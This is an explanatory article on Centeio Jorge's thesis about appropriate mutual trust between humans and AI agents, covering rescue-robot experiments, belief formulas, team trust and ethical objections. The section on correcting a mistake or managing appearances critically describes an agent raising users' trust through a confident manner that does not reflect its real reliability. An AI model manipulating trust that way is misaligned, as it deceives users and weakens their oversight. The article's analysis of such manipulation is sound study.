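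Each participant then played one mission with each of two robots, Argo and Bolt, which behaved identically once the mission started. One used a baseline plan that divided the effort equally and gave every participant the same half of the map, with one dry area and one wet one. The other assigned participants the areas they had said they were most willing to work in, so someone who objected only to water got both dry areas. About half the participants could change either plan before starting, as long as they and the robot kept an equal number of tasks, and the rest had to accept both as given.

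Participants who could change the plans made an average of 1.20 changes to the baseline plan and 0.37 to the willingness-based plan. Among the 64 people whose willingness varied between tasks, 56% would rather work again with the robot that had considered their willingness, 25% preferred the other robot, and most of the rest chose both. 14% correctly identified the robot that had considered their willingness but still preferred the other one.

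The willingness-based plan had no significant effect on trust in the robot, its perceived trustworthiness or team fluency, a measure of how smoothly people felt the team worked together. Among people who could not change the plan, for example, trust averaged 5.03 out of 7 with the willingness-based robot and 5.06 with the other robot. Every team rescued all the victims in time, and Centeio Jorge suggests this success kept the ratings high regardless of the plan.

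Teams that could change the plan finished about 19 seconds sooner, in missions with a five-minute limit. Centeio Jorge takes this as support for giving people a say in how a team divides its work. Some of the time saved may also have come from the revised plans themselves, if they shortened people's routes.

The researchers had told participants to stay out of the water, and the willingness-based robot usually kept them out of it, which may partly explain why they preferred it. The robot learned about willingness by asking, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can infer from behaviour what someone is willing to do.

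The researchers also asked what a robot should prioritize when it assigns tasks. Forty-eight people ranked achieving all the goals first, 37 ranked speed second, and 44 ranked their own willingness third. In comments, 21 people said their willingness should count for less when the stakes were high, or for more when they were low. Eight made the same point about urgency. But one participant thought willingness mattered more in critical situations.

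Participants also thought a robot should pay more attention to their willingness when the collaboration is long. On a seven-point scale, they rated its importance at 3.4 for a single mission of at most a day and at 4.1 for a year with up to five missions a week. Centeio Jorge concludes that a robot can prioritize performance in urgent or dangerous work, but should take people's preferences into account in less critical work or longer partnerships. The advice on less critical work and longer partnerships is based on what participants said they would want, because all of them had played only two short rescue missions.

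## The case for trust in both directions

Designers usually want people to trust a machine neither too much nor too little. The Delft researchers hold the machine's trust in people to the same standard, and they call the combination "appropriate mutual trust". Their argument has four steps:

1. Teams work better when their members trust each other appropriately.
2. An agent that makes decisions involving people therefore has to judge how far it can rely on them.
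3. How reliably a person acts depends partly on how much they trust the agent.
4. How much they trust the agent depends partly on whether they feel that it trusts them.

The claim about teams comes from research on people. Centeio Jorge relies on Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), who identified mutual trust, good communication and a shared understanding of the task as among the mechanisms behind effective teamwork. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers accept this less widely for teams that include machines. Lee and See (2004) pointed out that trust between people and automation lacks the symmetry of trust between two human colleagues, who each know that the other is judging them. Groom and Nass (2007) added that people find it hard to trust something that cannot feel guilt or betrayal.

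An agent that models its partner restores only some of the symmetry of mutual trust. But there is a case for judging people's trustworthiness even if mutual trust has no special value. A robot that has to choose a helper already relies on some assumption about who will come, so that assumption may as well be accurate.

### A warning to the driver

Suppose a human is driving the car from the earlier example. The agent detects a vehicle in the next lane and warns the driver not to change lanes. It then has to predict whether the driver will listen. If it wrongly expects the driver to listen, the cars may collide. The opposite mistake leads it to take control from a driver who would have stayed in the lane.

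In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggested that the agent could observe speed, braking and distance from other vehicles for clues to the driver's ability. It could count the times the driver has seen an instruction and ignored it for a clue to their willingness. Since drivers may ignore a system they doubt, the agent also has to estimate how much the driver trusts it.

This leads to beliefs about beliefs. In the table, *a* is the agent and *h* is the human. B again stands for a belief and TW for trustworthiness. The table omits the symbols for task and environment.

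| Expression | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| B_a(TW_h(a)) | The agent's trust in the human | The agent expects the driver to follow its warning |
| B_h(TW_a(h)) | The human's trust in the agent | The driver expects the agent's warnings to be sound |
| B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) | The agent's belief about the human's trust in it | The agent thinks the driver expects its warnings to be sound |

For mutual trust to be appropriate, the agent's trust in the human must match the human's actual trustworthiness:

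B_a(TW_h(a)) ≈ TW_h(a)

The human's trust in the agent must also match the agent's actual trustworthiness:

B_h(TW_a(h)) ≈ TW_a(h)

The nested belief, the agent's estimate of how much the human trusts it, helps the agent do its part. Suppose a driver follows 90% of warnings from a system they trust and 40% from one they doubt (the figures are invented). An agent that considers only driving skill will expect the same response in both cases. An agent that knows about the doubt can explain the warning or prepare to take over.

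An agent cannot easily detect that doubt. A driver who stays in lane may have trusted the warning or may have seen the other car. Tielman and colleagues write that a person's reliance on a system is not always enough to estimate their trust in it, and that constant questionnaires are impractical.

The two conditions also require only accuracy, so a team can meet them and still work badly. For example, if the agent keeps taking over too early, the driver may conclude that it is a poor judge of drivers and stop listening to it. Their low opinions of each other are then correct. To avoid this, an agent would have to consider how its decisions change the person as well as whether its current estimate is right.

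The last step of the argument concerns the human's belief about the agent's trust in them, which the formulas above also omit. Centeio Jorge and colleagues listed that belief as important in 2021 but focused on the agent's side, because designers can directly change only what the agent believes.

### Correcting a mistake or managing appearances

An agent that can estimate how a person sees it can also try to change that view. Centeio Jorge proposes that the agent should act to make this difference as small as possible:

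| B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) − B_a(TW_a(h)) |

The first term is how trustworthy the agent thinks the human finds it, and the second is how trustworthy the agent believes itself to be. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the agent should lower trust that is too high as well as raise trust that is too low. In the car, an agent that notices that the driver doubts its intelligence might start justifying its instructions.

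Both terms are the agent's own beliefs, so closing the gap improves the human's judgement only if those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the agent's warnings deserve a trust level of 0.6, but the agent rates itself at 0.9 and correctly estimates the driver's trust at 0.5. The driver is off by only 0.1, but the agent calculates a gap of 0.4. If it persuades the driver to trust it at 0.9, the gap closes, but the driver now trusts it 0.3 too much. Centeio Jorge therefore also requires the agent's belief about itself to approximate the truth.

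How the agent persuades also matters. Centeio Jorge writes that an agent may be able to change its trustworthiness "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". If the car explains that there is a vehicle in the driver's blind spot, the driver can check the mirror and learn something about how good the warnings are, which can correct a mistaken level of trust. A more confident voice may raise the driver's trust just as much, but it only changes how the car comes across and teaches the driver nothing about the warnings, even if the car deserves more trust.

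One practical test of a method for raising trust is whether it would work equally well for a worse agent. A confident voice would, but an explanation that drivers can check would soon expose a system that gives false alarms. Another test is whether the agent ever tries to lower its users' trust in it. Tielman and colleagues report that researchers have studied ways of raising trust much more than ways of lowering it. Companies that sell such systems have an obvious reason to prefer raising it.

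### What happened when a robot began to fail

Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) tested part of the argument in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*. Their experiment, which grew out of Bouman's master's thesis (2022), examined whether people become less reliable teammates when a robot starts making mistakes.

The 54 participants each played two games in a grid world, where they and a virtual robot had a limited time to move 25 boxes to a delivery zone. One teammate could carry a light box, but a heavy box needed both. A medium box could be carried alone or together, but anyone who carried it alone moved thirty times more slowly. The team earned ten points for each box and five more for keeping to the given order.

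The robot worked properly in both games for 27 participants. For the other 27, the researchers programmed it to fail in the second game by breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and going for three out of order. After each game, participants rated their trust in the robot, how much they liked it and their own trustworthiness towards it. The trustworthiness scale ran from −100 to 100, according to the published dataset, *Subjective and objective data from the master thesis*. The table gives the averages for each game.

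| Measure | Robot kept working | Robot failed in second game |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Liking of the robot (1 to 5) | 4.10 → 4.27 | 4.42 → 2.27 |
| Own trustworthiness (−100 to 100) | 48.0 → 59.3 | 45.7 → 30.6 |
| Seconds to respond to the robot's call for help | 12.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 30.4 |
| Calls for the robot's help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together ÷ boxes carried alone | 1.11 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 0.83 |

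The failures had a large effect on trust and a medium one on liking. The effects on self-rated trustworthiness and response time were small but statistically significant. The measures in the last two rows of the table changed in the expected direction, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues found no significant effect on either.

The experiment supports the claim that people become less reliable partners for an agent that performs badly, but it doesn't establish that the loss of trust was the cause. Trust and self-rated trustworthiness were correlated at 0.49, but the failures could have lowered each separately. The questions used to measure them were also nearly identical. Participants rated their confidence in the robot's actions, then how far the robot could have confidence in theirs.

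People may have been playing sensibly. Someone who wants the team to score well has good reason not to rush to help a robot that drops boxes, and the researchers acknowledge that people could have chosen some of the measured behaviour for efficiency. Such a person becomes less dependable for the robot but stays loyal to the team. In an earlier study without teamwork, Salem and colleagues (2015) found signs that lower trust might not make people less willing to do what a robot asked.

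The experiment did not test whether people respond badly to feeling distrusted, because the robot never expressed an opinion of them. Centeio Jorge still cites it in the thesis when arguing that a person who believes a robot distrusts them will probably cooperate less. RescueBot did report its trust in people, but it rarely distrusted them. One of the propositions that accompany the thesis is that an agent's trust in a human affects the human's trust in the agent. But Centeio Jorge also writes that it is unclear how people would react to an agent that signalled distrust. For now, the claim that people respond badly to an agent's distrust relies mostly on an analogy with relationships between people.

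### From pairs to teams

The formulas describe one human and one agent, but a rescue team may include several of each. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, including Centeio Jorge and Tielman, 2023) presents a framework for larger groups. In it, a person, an agent, a pair or the whole team can trust or be trusted. For instance, a firefighter might trust two colleagues individually but doubt that they work well as a pair.

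Centeio Jorge describes how the group broke team trust down into the beliefs of individual members. Each member has some degree of trust in every other member, in every pair and in the team as a whole. In a team of three, each member has six beliefs (two about individuals, three about pairs and one about the team), for a total of 18. A team of four has 40, and every new task can change them.

These beliefs also influence each other. People often judge a colleague by how much others seem to trust them, so a robot that visibly avoids asking one firefighter for help could lower that person's standing with everyone else. An agent's mistake therefore does more harm in a team than in a pair.

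It is unclear how to combine so many beliefs into one measure. In organisational psychology, team trust usually means a belief that the members share. Tielman and colleagues ask whether humans and agents can share such a belief. They imagine a person and an AI agent assessing a new teammate from the same newspaper article. The two might reach the same verdict, but the person may have drawn on memories of similar people, and the agent on quite different knowledge. Researchers have no method for comparing or combining the two assessments, and few studies include teams of more than two.

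Tielman and colleagues also leave open whether trust within human teams is the right model for teams of humans and AI agents. People's trust in an agent may depend on the company that built it or the manager who introduced it, neither of which belongs to the team.

### Enough trust for the task

Keeping dozens of beliefs accurate takes effort. Some researchers argue that a team needs only sufficient trust for the task, a view called "trust satisficing". The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Tielman and colleagues similarly ask whether careful calibration is always worth the time and mental effort, since teams often have to work quickly.

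Satisficing makes sense for a single decision. If the car needs to be at least 80% sure that the driver will follow a warning, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 90% or 97%. More precision is useful only near the threshold.

But setting a minimum level of trust does not prevent too much trust. A driver who trusts the car enough to follow its warnings may also trust it enough to stop watching the road. The required level also changes with the stakes, so a team with enough trust for one task may not have enough for the next. A team can use satisficing to decide how much precision to aim for, but it still needs to know roughly how trustworthy its members are.

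### Ethical objections

An agent can misjudge people, and its decisions may hide the error. If it stops giving someone difficult tasks, that person never gets a chance to prove it wrong. They lose responsibility and opportunities to learn, and colleagues may come to see them as the agent does. Centeio Jorge warns that people who feel misjudged may start to distrust the agent in return, then bypass or even sabotage it.

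Centeio Jorge replies that agents should communicate better and sometimes explore by giving a task to someone they doubt in order to learn more. People should be able to object when they feel misjudged, and nobody should be consistently left out of certain tasks without consenting. These are reasonable safeguards for routine work, but in a burning building a team can't easily risk testing a doubtful estimate. An agent that already distrusts someone may also give little weight to their objection.

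Tielman and colleagues suggest that agents should perhaps lean towards trusting humans too much, especially in morally sensitive situations. That would reduce wrongful distrust, but it would make trust in the two directions unequal. They still think an agent should sometimes distrust or even disobey a person, for instance when that person lacks important information.

Exclusion from work could affect whole groups. An agent that infers willingness from behaviour may misread people with disabilities, people who communicate in unusual ways or people from other cultures. An employer could then use an agent's score for one task to label someone generally untrustworthy. Centeio Jorge proposes inclusive criteria for each context, checks for bias and human oversight. The formal definition helps in principle, because it ties every judgement to a task and an environment, but nothing stops an employer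 from ignoring those limits. Checks for bias can show that one group receives lower scores, but it is hard to establish whether those scores are wrong without an independent measure of trustworthiness.

Even an accurate agent could reduce people's autonomy. If it decides who does what, its teammates may feel sidelined and lose motivation, and it becomes unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Centeio Jorge replies that people should be able to see and change an agent's recommendations, and that clear rules should reserve some decisions for humans. But elsewhere in the thesis, Centeio Jorge acknowledges that this kind of control takes effort users may be unwilling or unable to give. It also suits planning better than emergencies, since a driver has no time to review a car's assessment of them when the car is about to crash.

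The military objection is harder to answer with better design, because a more effective human-machine team is also more effective in war. Centeio Jorge writes that armed forces are among the largest sponsors of this kind of technology and that its best-funded applications are likely to be in warfare. A human pilot's personal risk and moral judgement can restrain an attack. Uncrewed systems make a strike seem less risky, so states may use force more often and conflicts may escalate more easily. It may also be unclear who is accountable for the deaths these systems cause.

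Centeio Jorge answers that the thesis is meant for civilian purposes and is not intended to contribute to escalation. The thesis mentions Dutch and American programmes that study ethical limits for military AI, but Centeio Jorge concedes that they guarantee nothing. The field also has close links with the military. One co-author of the 2024 paper by Centeio Jorge and colleagues worked at the US Air Force Academy and had funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which also supported a co-author of the 2026 overview. Those grants don't make either paper a weapons project, and the 2024 paper describes a planned search and rescue experiment. But the methods are published and not specific to rescue work, so the researchers' intentions cannot determine who uses them.
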